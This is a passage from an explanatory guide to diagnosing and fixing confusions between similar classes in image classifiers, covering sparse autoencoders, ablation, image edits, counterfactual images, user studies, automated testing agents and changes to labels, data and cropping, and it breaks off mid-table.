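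Ranking units by their contribution works less well when a single unit responds to several features. If unit A responds to noodles, steep sides and long handles, its contribution of +1.2 combines all three, and the images that activate it most will seem to have little in common.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, of which only a few may be active at once. A common version calculates:

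z = TopK(W₁ × (h − c) + b)

rebuilt h = W₂ × z + c

Here h is the list of activations and z is the longer list of features. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. The classifier does not change, and training needs no labels. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on vision transformer activations from randomly chosen image patches.

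Each column of W₂ gives the combination of units that represents one feature. Multiplying that combination by the weight differences turns the contributions of units into contributions of features. For the wok photograph, with c equal to zero, an autoencoder might find:

| Feature | Activation | Amounts it adds to A, B and C, per unit of activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | 1.0 | 1, 0, 0.5 | +0.7 |
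| Steep sides | 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | +0.3 |
| Long handle | 1.0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | +0.4 |

The features rebuild the original activations of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and the gap is still 0.4. But half of A's activation came from noodles, which the ranking of units didn't show. Without the noodles the gap would be −0.3, so the model would have classified the same wok as a frying pan if it had been empty.

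Real autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the part they miss also contributes to the gap. When the gap is as small as 0.4, that part could decide the answer, so the developer should calculate its contribution too.

*Line of Sight* (2025) gives some evidence that a small number of features can capture the difference between two classes. It studied steering vectors that push a vision-language model's internal activations towards one ImageNet class and away from another. Fewer than 100 autoencoder features were enough to approximate a steering vector well, and approximations with as few as 20 features steered the model about as well as the original vector. Features with positive coefficients were active on images of one class, and features with negative coefficients were active on images of the other.

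### Sparse autoencoders and misclassified images

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched for errors in CLIP using sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features, 64 of which were active for each image. For each ImageNet class, they measured how much each feature normally contributed on training images of that class. They then examined images of other things that CLIP confidently assigned to the class, and flagged any feature that contributed far more than normal. A typical threshold is three standard deviations above the mean.

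Manual inspection of the flagged features found more than 220 failures of four kinds. They came from words with two meanings, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text visible in the image, and spurious features. A classifier with a fixed output neuron for each class does not take class names as input, so the failures caused by the wording of those names are specific to models like CLIP.

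In the same study, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate melanomas from other skin lesions, using the outputs of a version of CLIP made for dermatology. Two of the most influential features represented a red or pink tint in the background, which counted as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

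The classifier therefore missed 40.1% of melanomas, up from 19.5%. With equal numbers of each class, overall accuracy would have fallen only from 74.3% to 71.4%. A second classifier, trained with random variation in the red feature, lost about 5 points of accuracy on melanomas instead of 21.

Most of the features were not this clear. The largest experiment on interpretability studied the 17,455 features that were active often enough, and the images that activated a typical feature had little in common visually. Features with stronger activations were easier to interpret (correlation 0.75), which is helpful because they also tend to contribute more to the prediction. However, the top-ranked feature can still have no recognisable meaning.

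Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to the fine-grained task of telling aircraft models apart. Several features corresponded to recognisable parts of an aircraft. Sharma suppressed selected features, and separately blurred patches of the images, to measure the effect on the logits and the margins between classes. Some features still responded to several different things and located the relevant part of the image only roughly. Both are serious drawbacks when two aircraft differ in one small detail.

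Another way to choose features is to start from a cell of the confusion matrix. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that does this for text. Their example model sorts news articles into four topics, and the autoencoder has 6,144 features. If a user selects science articles that the model labels as business, the tool finds the articles that activate each feature, calculates what share of them were misclassified in this way, and ranks the features by that share. The calculation isn't specific to text, so it would also work for woks and frying pans.

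The ranking can be misleading when a feature is active on only a few articles. A feature that is active on five articles, three of them errors, scores 60% and outranks one that is active on 400 articles with 100 errors, which scores 25%. The tool displays how often each feature is active, which helps users notice this. A high score also shows only that errors are common when the feature is active. The feature's contribution to the gap between the two classes' logits would show whether it pushes the model towards the wrong class.

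Five doctoral students tried the tool and generally found the rankings helpful and clear. However, some features with high error rates came from articles that seemed ambiguous, and the short extracts shown were not enough to tell whether the model or the label was wrong. Some students also doubted the quality of the autoencoder because they couldn't interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour on new text.

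When a developer searches thousands of features, some will match any set of errors by chance. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of a vision-language model's false alarms about dangers to construction workers, guards against this by splitting its images into two parts. It ranks the features on one part, by how well they indicate objects such as a worker or an excavator, and evaluates them on the other. A developer with 18 confused wok images has too few to split, and would need to collect more before trusting a feature chosen from thousands.

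## Testing whether a feature causes the confusion

Suppose a developer suspects that long handles make the network mistake woks for frying pans. This suspicion involves three separate claims: the misclassified photographs show long handles, the network represents handles, and its answer depends on them.

Counting can show whether long handles are more common in the confused photographs than in the correctly classified ones. The person counting ideally doesn't know which photographs are which. If 14 of the 18 confused woks have a long handle but only 20 of the 78 correctly classified woks do, long handles are associated with the error. This doesn't show that they cause it, because long handles may also be associated with something else, such as the wok being empty and photographed for a shop catalogue.

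The network represents handles if its hidden activations differ according to whether the photograph contains a handle. A unit that responds to handles is evidence of this, and so is a probe that detects handles in new photographs. But a network can represent a feature that has no effect on its answer.

To test whether handles cause the confusion, the developer has to change the handle, keep everything else the same and see whether the gap between the two logits changes. If it does, handles are a cause, but they may be a minor one. For example, if removing the handle corrects 6 of the 14 confused woks that have one, handles account for 6 of the 18 errors, and something else explains the other 12.

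### Switching off units

Unit ablation means switching off a hidden unit for every image and counting the errors again. In the last hidden layer, this adds little to the calculation in the previous section, because removing a unit changes the gap by exactly that unit's contribution. Ablation is more informative in earlier layers, where a unit's effect depends on all the layers after it.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed individual units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured accuracy on ImageNet and on photographs of 365 kinds of place. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class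 by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, though removing any single unit changed overall accuracy by no more than about one point.

An earlier study found that units responding selectively to one class mattered little to overall accuracy, and questioned whether they were worth studying. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result for overall accuracy, but found that removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on some individual class.

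The worst-affected of 365 classes will show some drop in accuracy by chance, so these figures need a baseline. When the researchers removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer, the worst drops were smaller. They also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference. This comparison somewhat favours the chosen units because only they were selected for their effect on accuracy. Units with larger weights also tended to do more damage when removed, so a fairer control would use random units whose weights are about as large as those of the suspected unit.

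These experiments measured accuracy, not which wrong class the model chose. For a confusable pair, the developer should count errors in both directions. Suppose that switching off a unit that responds to handles reduces the number of woks mistaken for frying pans from 18 to 9, and that none of 99 comparable units has as large an effect. The network evidently uses this unit to choose between the two classes. But if the number of frying pans mistaken for woks rises from 12 to 40, total errors between the pair increase from 30 to 49, because the unit was also helping the network recognise frying pans, most of which have long handles.

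If ablation changes nothing, the network may still depend on the feature, because other units may carry the same information. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with a random half of the units in its last convolutional layer switched off at each step. Information about each class then spread over many units, and removing any one of them did much less damage. Later layers can also compensate for a missing unit, though units in the same layer cannot, since they receive nothing from it. Removing several related units together reduces this problem.

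Setting an activation to zero may also put the network in a state that no real image produces. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with its value from a different input (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*). If the model misclassified an image of a wok, a developer could replace the handle unit's activation with its value from a wok image that the model classified correctly.

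### Changing the image

Editing the photograph removes a feature from every unit at once, so backup units are no longer a concern. Adding a feature also gives a simple measure of dependence, which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, call the spurious score:

spurious score = images that switch to class b when the feature is added / images without the feature that the model did not already predict as b

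They used it to check models with planted faults. In one case, they added a hospital tag to the training X-rays of children's hands from one age group, so that a model could identify that group by the tag alone. They called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores stayed below 0.1 for every planted feature and every class.

The same models show why a heat map can't replace this experiment. On X-rays with a tag, the heat maps of normal models also highlighted the tag, although adding the tag rarely changed those models' predictions.

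Removing a feature from an image is harder than adding one. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) points out that masking an object exactly leaves its outline visible, while covering it with a rectangle can hide much of the picture. If a wok's handle is masked exactly, the handle-shaped hole may still affect the network as the handle did.

Edited photographs may also look unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to the edit itself. One control is to add a meaningless patch of the same size, as in the baseball experiment. Another is to record the direction of each change as well as how often the answer flips.

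An experiment with artificial images shows why it is useful to record direction. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, they also linked the animals' colour and block shape to the class. They then changed one attribute at a time. R² is the share of the variation in the model's logit explained by the size of the change.

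| Attribute changed | Link to the class in training | Predictions flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Defines the class | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour | Planted | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | Planted | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bending of the body | None | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Rotation | None | 3.5% | 0.00 |
| Background | None | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Bending the body flipped almost as many predictions as changing the block shape, so flip rates alone would not have shown which of the two the model had learned to associate with a class. But bending raised the logit about as often as it lowered it, whereas changing the block shape moved it fairly consistently in one direction. A developer who edits handles should therefore check that longer handles move the gap towards "frying pan" and shorter ones move it back.

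### Photographs with the feature but without the object

Real photographs avoid the problems of editing. If a model predicts "hummingbird" for a bird feeder with no bird near it, something other than the bird must be enough to produce the answer. Neuhaus and colleagues searched ImageNet for features of this kind in four steps:

1. For each class, they took the contribution of every last-layer hidden unit to the class's logit, over all the training images of that class. Principal component analysis then found the combinations of units whose contributions varied most between images. One such combination separated the hummingbirds at feeders from the rest.
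2. They generated an image for each combination, starting from plain grey, and kept the ten per class whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class.
3. A researcher looked at each generated image, the five training images with the most of that component, and heat maps. A combination counted as spurious if all of these pointed to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total.
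4. A second person checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

The Spurious ImageNet dataset tests whether the features affect classifiers' predictions. It contains 75 photographs for each of 100 features, all showing the feature but not the object. Each photograph was included only if two people agreed that it met this description and at least two of four classifiers still predicted the object's class.

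A model's score is the probability that it assigns a higher class probability to a real photograph of the class than to a photograph with only the feature. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the score after the researchers removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logit.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score without spurious components |
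|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| EVA-G | Other large collections, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

For the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet, the photograph without the object scored higher in about one comparison in five. Training first on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for bird feeders and flags, halved that rate. These models all date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

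Some features explain particular confusions. In ImageNet, water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often fireboats, and models classify many fountains with a jet as fireboats. Models also classify photographs of bees on a bird feeder as "hummingbird". Other features cause errors outside the test set. Graffiti without a train is classified as "freight car", but this error never appears in the confusion matrix because ImageNet has no class for graffiti.

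The scores exaggerate how often a feature alone triggers a class, because the researchers kept only photographs that two classifiers had already misclassified. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four classifiers and also supplied the ranking of candidate photographs, so its score is probably too low. Another robust ResNet-50, which the researchers did not use to select photographs, still scored only 0.651.

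A real photograph also contains things other than the feature being tested. Many of the "bird feeder" photographs showed red flowers, which the same component detects. To isolate the effect of the handle, a developer would need a second set of photographs of similar kitchens without long-handled objects, and would compare how often the classifier predicts "frying pan" for each set.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) argues that locating, licensing and annotating each photograph by hand makes large tests impractical, so it generates images instead. It also checks whether the generator is causing the errors. On generated images of peafowl, a classifier was 100% accurate when the suspected feature was absent. When the feature was present, every misclassified image was labeled "fire truck", the class that the feature suggested. A flaw in the generator would be unlikely to produce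 this pattern.

### Counterfactual images

The methods so far require a candidate feature to test, and a counterfactual image can supply one. It is a version of a photograph changed just enough for the classifier to predict b instead of a, so the difference between the two versions points to what the decision depends on.

The smallest change that flips the model's prediction is usually useless because it is adversarial noise that people can barely see. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that a good counterfactual needs a visible change, preferably to one concept at a time. It also argues that each photograph should have several counterfactuals, to reveal the different features the model relies on.

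Many recent methods use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. DiME, an early example, adds noise to the photograph, then uses the classifier's gradients to steer the noise removal towards the target class. According to *FiRe* (2026), this is slow because the classifier needs a clean image, which DiME has to generate from the noisy one at every step. FastDiME estimates the clean image in a single calculation, but errors in the estimate can make the steering unstable. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines the edits to the regions that matter most to the classifier's decision, and updates those regions during the process. It reports running over 30 times faster than the baseline, with comparable or better results on five datasets. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) replaces diffusion with flow matching, which learns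 a more direct route from the original image to the target class, and also reports a large speedup.

Some methods explain a different classifier from the one under investigation. Prominent earlier methods needed a second network trained to resist adversarial images, so Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, designed a method for ordinary classifiers. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises the use of separate classifiers that work on noisy images, and builds a classifier into the diffusion model. This built-in classifier suits someone choosing a new model better than someone who has to explain an existing one.

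The generator can also add changes that don't affect the classifier's prediction. If photographs of woks usually show steam, a diffusion model may add steam when it makes a pan more like a wok, even if the classifier responded only to the deeper sides. The developer can check this by undoing the changes one at a time. CounterFlow reports its best results on realism and success at switching the class, but neither measure would reveal the problem.

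Deliberately training a classifier to have a known fault gives a stronger test. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) trained a smile classifier on faces in which smiling was linked to gender. It then used a separate gender classifier to measure whether the counterfactuals changed apparent gender along with the smile, as they should if they reflect what the smile classifier learned.

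For a confusable pair, the most relevant images to start from are the confused ones. Steering the 18 misclassified woks towards "wok" shows which changes would have corrected their classifications. If most of the resulting images have shorter handles, this strengthens the suspicion that handles cause the confusion.

### Whether explanations help people find faults

A sound test can still fail to help the person using it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated the model from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a model that relied on the background, the median ratings with three kinds of heat map were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted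 the wrong part of the image, but many did not reject the model. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. The researchers caution that people may rely less on predictions in less familiar tasks.

The 2022 study had 200 participants and told only some of them which spurious features to look for. It compared heat maps, a ranking of influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines. These are the median ratings:

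| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led people to reject a faulty model, and only when they knew what to look for. Among people who had not been told what to look for, heat maps and TCAV still lowered the faulty model's rating by a point. This is too little to stop a faulty model from being sold, but it might be enough to make a developer look further.

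*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations often contain substantial information about an unknown spurious feature, in a form that people can't easily see but that a program trained to compare explanations could use. This result is consistent with the user studies, which tested what people notice, and it suggests that the weakness may lie in how people read the explanations.

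Counterfactual images have helped people somewhat more than other explanations, but not clearly more than sorted images. Sixt and colleagues asked 240 people to work out which attributes mattered to the model that classified the invented animals. Some saw counterfactuals, others saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network, and the rest saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by logit. People did better with the grid than with the concepts, and about as well as with the counterfactuals, although the counterfactuals made some attributes easier to identify. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), which reviewed earlier user studies, also found mixed support for counterfactuals. A grid takes little work to make, so a developer could start by sorting all the wok images by the gap between their "frying pan" and "wok" logits.

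*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when given uninformative explanations than when given none.

### Automated hypothesis testing

People often miss faults they aren't looking for, so some researchers have automated the search. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a program in which a language model proposes features that a classifier may rely on and tests them. It can generate images, edit them and read the classifier's scores. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new images of the object with and without the suspected feature. If the scores don't differ enough, it tries another hypothesis, for up to ten rounds.

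The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted faults, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. Its conclusions predicted the models' scores better than those of MAIA, an earlier agent that doesn't check its conclusions in this way. Another language model compared the conclusions with the true fault. Even for strong faults, it chose SAIA's conclusions over those of three other methods only 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

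Another ten models each relied on two features. When a high score required both, SAIA found both in 80% of cases. When either was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. MAIA never found both. Missing a second feature is a serious limitation when studying confusions, which can easily have more than one cause.

The planted faults were also simpler than natural ones. Each test model was an object detector whose score dropped if a second detector failed to find the chosen feature. On real models, SAIA found that CLIP associates teachers with classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues note that the results depend on the quality of the generated images, and that the language model's assumptions may limit what it tests.

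SAIA searches for features that raise the score of one class, but it works with any model that gives images a score. A developer could use the gap between the "frying pan" and "wok" logits as the score to find features that move images of woks towards "frying pan". No published test has shown how well this works. *DEXTER* (2025) automates a related task. It uses a diffusion model to generate images that strongly activate a classifier, then describes in words what the classifier relies on. For the class "dog sled", the five most active features in the last hidden layer were all spurious according to an existing set of annotations.

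Evaluating such agents is difficult. Haklay and colleagues built one that explains the components of language models, and compared its explanations with six published analyses. The agent designed its own experiments, using about 14 tool calls per component, but did about as well as a language model that answered once from a fixed set of results. The language model inside the agent had apparently memorised at least one of the published analyses. The published explanations also weren't fully reliable. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in a test on 150 texts it attended most strongly to the previous token (a word or part of one) only 42% of the time.

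An agent that appears to discover the bird feeder problem in ImageNet might be repeating what it has read, so planted faults that no one has published are a better test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys such agents and reports that tools for interpreting a network's activations have not yet clearly helped them, and that some rely on behaviour alone. SAIA, one of these, can show that a classifier's answer depends on a feature, but not which units represent that feature.

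## Correcting confusions through labels, examples and augmentation

How to fix a confusion between two classes depends largely on its cause. If a model confuses woks with frying pans, adding photographs of woks will not help if many of them are mislabeled. When nearly every frying pan in the training set has a long handle, the examples lack variety, and even perfect labels will not fix that.

### Changing the labels

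When two classes mean the same thing, the simplest repair is to merge them. This needs no retraining, because the developer can add up the softmax probabilities of the merged classes. Merging can also correct errors that involve a third class. Suppose a model gives a photograph of sunglasses 35% for "sunglass", 25% for "sunglasses" and 40% for "ski mask". It wrongly predicts "ski mask", but merging the first two classes would give them 60% and correct the prediction. After merging, the model no longer separates the merged classes. This doesn't matter for sunglasses, but it would defeat the purpose of a model that separates benign from malignant tumours.

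Classes that differ but have a vague boundary need a better definition. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), a study of text classification, has a language model write a separate rule for each direction of a confusion. The language model reads notes on texts of class A that the classifier assigned to class B, picks out three to five recurring signals, and writes an if-then rule for when a text belongs to A. Annotators could use a similar rule to decide whether a deep pan with one long handle is a wok. Such a rule depends on the misclassified examples being labeled correctly, so the developer should check those labels first.

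If a test photograph shows both objects, accepting either label makes the error count fairer but doesn't change the model. Training with one label per image still penalizes the model for giving "frying pan" a high probability on a photograph labelled "wok" that shows both. To change what the model learns, the developer has to list both classes in the training labels and give each class its own yes-or-no output, or crop the photograph so that it shows one object. Similarly, correcting wrong labels in the test set changes the measured confusion rate, but the developer has to correct the training labels to change the model.

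A label can also be too broad. Huang and Mayer (2026), in *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, studied a detector that finds aircraft in satellite images and sorts them into ten classes. They split one class, the Airbus A330, by fuselage length because it includes a shorter and a longer version. As a control, they also split a class with only one version. Compared with the control, splitting the A330 class changed average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed aircraft and false alarms) by 0.0001, while the random seed alone could change it by 0.025. More accurate sub-labels might still help, because the measurements were so coarse that sorting by length alone would put about a quarter of the A330s in the wrong group.

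### Collecting the missing examples

Models recognize some classes poorly because they have seen too few examples of them. In Huang and Mayer's data, the ARJ21, a regional jet, appeared in only 27 training images, and the detector never predicted it. Showing those images about ten times as often raised the ARJ21's average precision on test images from 0 to 0.139. The Boeing 777, another rare class, was not in the repeated images, and the detector still never predicted it, so longer training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Even with the repeated images, the detector predicted "ARJ21" only about 7% as often as expected from the class's share of the training data.

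Repetition can also backfire. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) reports an experiment with a ten-class image classifier that had only 100 cats to learn from, and compares several ways of adding more:

| Cat images added | Accuracy on cats | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 81.5% |
| The same 100 cats, repeated | 14.7% | 79.9% |
| Generated by models trained on the same 100 cats | 29.5% and 43.0% | 81.6% and 83.5% |
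| Generated by pretrained models | 69.4% and 66.9% | 86.2% and 84.8% |
| New photographs | 71.3% | 86.0% |

Repeating the cat images made the classifier worse, perhaps because it memorised them. Images from pretrained generators were almost as good as new photographs, but those from generators trained only on the same 100 cat images were much less useful, so most of the benefit seems to come from pretraining. Neither experiment shows why repetition helped with the aircraft and not with the cats. One difference is that the detector's average precision for the ARJ21 started at zero, so repetition could not lower it.

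When a spurious feature causes the confusion, the developer needs examples that break the link between the feature and the class. Suppose the training set has 1,000 woks, 300 of them with long handles, and 1,000 frying pans, 900 of them with long handles. A long-handled object in this set is three times as likely to be a frying pan as a wok. Collecting more woks at random would not break the link, because only about 30% of the new ones would have long handles. Adding only long-handled woks would work, but it would take 6,000 of them to raise the long-handled share of woks to 90%, the same as for pans. Collecting the rare combination for both classes takes far fewer new images. With 600 more long-handled woks and 600 more short-handled pans, each class would have 900 long-handled objects among 1,600 images.

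If photographs of a rare combination are hard to find, the developer can try composing them from existing images. *ForAug* (2025) uses such controlled compositions to reduce bias, and reports ImageNet accuracy gains of up to 6 percentage points for vision transformers. The gains were lower for smaller models that already had strong augmentation. Because the paper's figures are for overall accuracy, they don't show which confusions the compositions removed.

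### Collecting near the boundary

Without a known spurious feature, the developer can collect images that the model finds hard to assign to either class. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, explains why these are informative, using logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. If p is the predicted probability of one class, each training example adds information about the position of the boundary in proportion to

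p × (1 − p)

For a confusable pair, the gap between the two logits determines p. At a gap of 0, p is 0.5 and the product p(1 − p) is 0.25, its maximum. The product falls to 0.235 at a gap of 0.5 and to 0.0066 at a gap of 5. A photograph with a gap of 0.5 gives about 35 times as much information about the boundary as one with a gap of 5, if their features are similar in size. In a deep network, this calculation applies only to the last layer, because training also changes the features that feed it.

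A developer can run the model on unlabelled photographs and label those where the "wok" and "frying pan" logits are highest and closest together. This misses woks that the model misclassifies as frying pans with high confidence, because the gap between their two logits is large. A random sample would include some of these errors. The textbook recommends also including examples that cover the whole range of the features.

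Huang and Mayer tested a version of this on the A220 and the A350, which the detector confused despite their very different sizes. They made 16 slightly different copies of the last layer and looked for aircraft on which the copies disagreed. They then showed the detector the 50 images richest in such aircraft about ten times as often. Disagreement over the pair fell by 53%, and the A350's average precision on test images rose from 0.582 to 0.619. But the A220's fell by 0.041, and the detector's predictions shifted from A220 towards A350. As Huang and Mayer acknowledge, the detector may have learned to favour the A350 rather than to tell the two apart. Confusion rates in both directions would help to settle this, because one would fall and the other would rise if the boundary had only moved.

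The experiment also reused existing images, so it is only indirect evidence for collecting new ones. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) generated new images, but only from the training examples that a network learns slowly. On ImageNet, augmenting 65% of the data this way gave higher accuracy than an earlier method that augmented all of it. Choosing examples by difficulty evidently helps, but 65% is a broad selection and was not based on particular class pairs.

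### How random cropping can create a confusion

Training can also make a network confuse classes whose photographs and labels are fine. Most image networks train with data augmentation, which randomly alters each image every time it is used in training, so that the network learns from more variety. The most common kind, the random resized crop, cuts out a rectangle of random size and position, usually covering between 8% and 100% of the image's area, and resizes it to the network's input size. If every share of the area in that range is equally likely, about 18% of the crops keep less than a quarter of the photograph.

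Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, found that cropping raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet but lowered it sharply for a few classes. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The harm carried over to other tasks. When they reused the network's features to identify species in a different dataset, accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30%.

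Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, traced the damage to pairs of classes, such as "car" and "wheel". A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car", so the network is trained on similar pictures of wheels under two labels. Suppose that 600 similar close-ups come from car photographs and 400 from wheel photographs. If the network can't distinguish them, its loss is lowest when it gives "car" a probability of 60%. It will then predict "car" for a wheel photograph that looks like those close-ups, so the crops of cars reduce accuracy on the wheel class.

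To see how confusions changed with cropping, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50s at each of ten settings, ranging from crops as small as 8% of the image to crops that kept at least 99%. They first checked how much of the accuracy loss from stronger cropping was due to the labels. The 50 classes that lost the most accuracy under the original labels lost about 5 percentage points on average, but only 1 point with multi-label annotations. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. The barn spider class's apparent loss was mostly a labelling problem, since its multi-label accuracy was highest with the strongest cropping.

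### Four kinds of confused pair

To sort the remaining confusions, Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often two labels are valid for the same image:

overlap(a, b) = images for which both a and b are valid / images for which a is valid

Like the confusion rate, this has a direction. If 40 of 50 keyboard photographs also show a mouse, but only 40 of 100 mouse photographs show a keyboard, the overlap is 80% one way and 40% the other. They combined it with two measures of how similar the classes are in meaning, one based on their positions in a hierarchy of words and the other on a language model's representations of their names. This separates four kinds of pair:

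| Kind | Meaning | Example | Overlap in the example | Share of confusions | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Almost the same | Sunglass and sunglasses | 87% | 16% | Merge the classes |
| Co-occurring | Different | Seashore and sandbar | 64% | 21% | Accept several labels, and collect images of each alone |
| Fine-grained | Similar | Frying pan and wok | 9% | 53% | Collect images near the boundary, or change the augmentation |
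| Unrelated | Different | Bath towel and pillow | 0% | 10% | Change the augmentation |

The last column follows from the causes and is not part of their classification. The shares cover only confusions that strong cropping made worse, on the most affected classes other than animals, so they do not describe ImageNet's confusions in general. Co-occurring pairs also include real errors. If a crop of an academic gown shows only the mortarboard, the network learns to predict "academic gown" for a mortarboard without a gown, which is still an error under multi-label annotation.

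The sorting involves some judgement. Frying pans and Dutch ovens count as fine-grained, and bath towels and pillows as unrelated, though neither pair has any overlap. Yet the towel and pillow score higher for similarity in the word hierarchy (0.59, against 0.40), and the two pairs score almost the same on the other measure. Kirichenko and colleagues call their measures approximate, so a developer should look at the images before choosing a repair from the table.

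Stronger cropping often shifted errors from one direction to the other as well as adding new ones. The rate at which the network mistook frying pans for woks rose 3.4 percentage points from its lowest level, while the rate at which it mistook woks for frying pans was 2.6 points below its highest level, which occurred with weaker cropping. These changes are small, since 3.4 points is fewer than two of the 50 validation images in a class, although averaging over ten networks removes most of the variation between training runs. For bath towels and pillows, almost all the change was in one direction. The rate at which towels were mistaken for pillows rose 4.4 points, while the reverse rate was only 0.6 points below its highest level.

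### Changing the rival class

Balestriero and colleagues tried to prevent cropping from harming some classes by applying random crops only to the classes that benefited from them. The classes left uncropped still lost accuracy at about the same pace as before. The researchers concluded that cropping influences the whole network, so exempting 1% to 5% of the classes barely changes the result.

Kirichenko and colleagues offer a different explanation. When wheels are exempted from cropping, the network still sees crops of cars that look like wheels, so the source of the confusion remains. The exempted classes also lose the benefits of cropping, which teaches a network to recognise an object from different parts and at different sizes. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) found cropping to be the most useful transformation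 for two object-recognition tasks, even though small crops can miss the object. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the exemption, accuracy on the 50 most affected classes was 43.0%, compared with 53.9% under ordinary cropping, probably because these classes had lost the benefits of cropping.

Their own repair changes the rival class in three steps:

1. For every class, count the false positives (images of other classes that the network assigns to it) at each strength of cropping.
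2. Select the 10, 30 or 50 classes whose false positives rise most with strong cropping.
3. For each selected class, use the strength that gives the fewest false positives and missed images combined. Keep the strongest cropping for all other classes.

Suppose that for "car" the strongest cropping gives 40 false positives and 8 missed cars. Requiring each crop to cover at least 40% of the image gives 25 and 12, and no cropping gives 22 and 21. The totals are 48, 37 and 43, so the method chooses the 40% limit. Counting only false positives would have removed cropping entirely and raised the number of missed cars from 8 to 21.

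The network then trains from scratch with these settings. The table shows accuracy under the original labels.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
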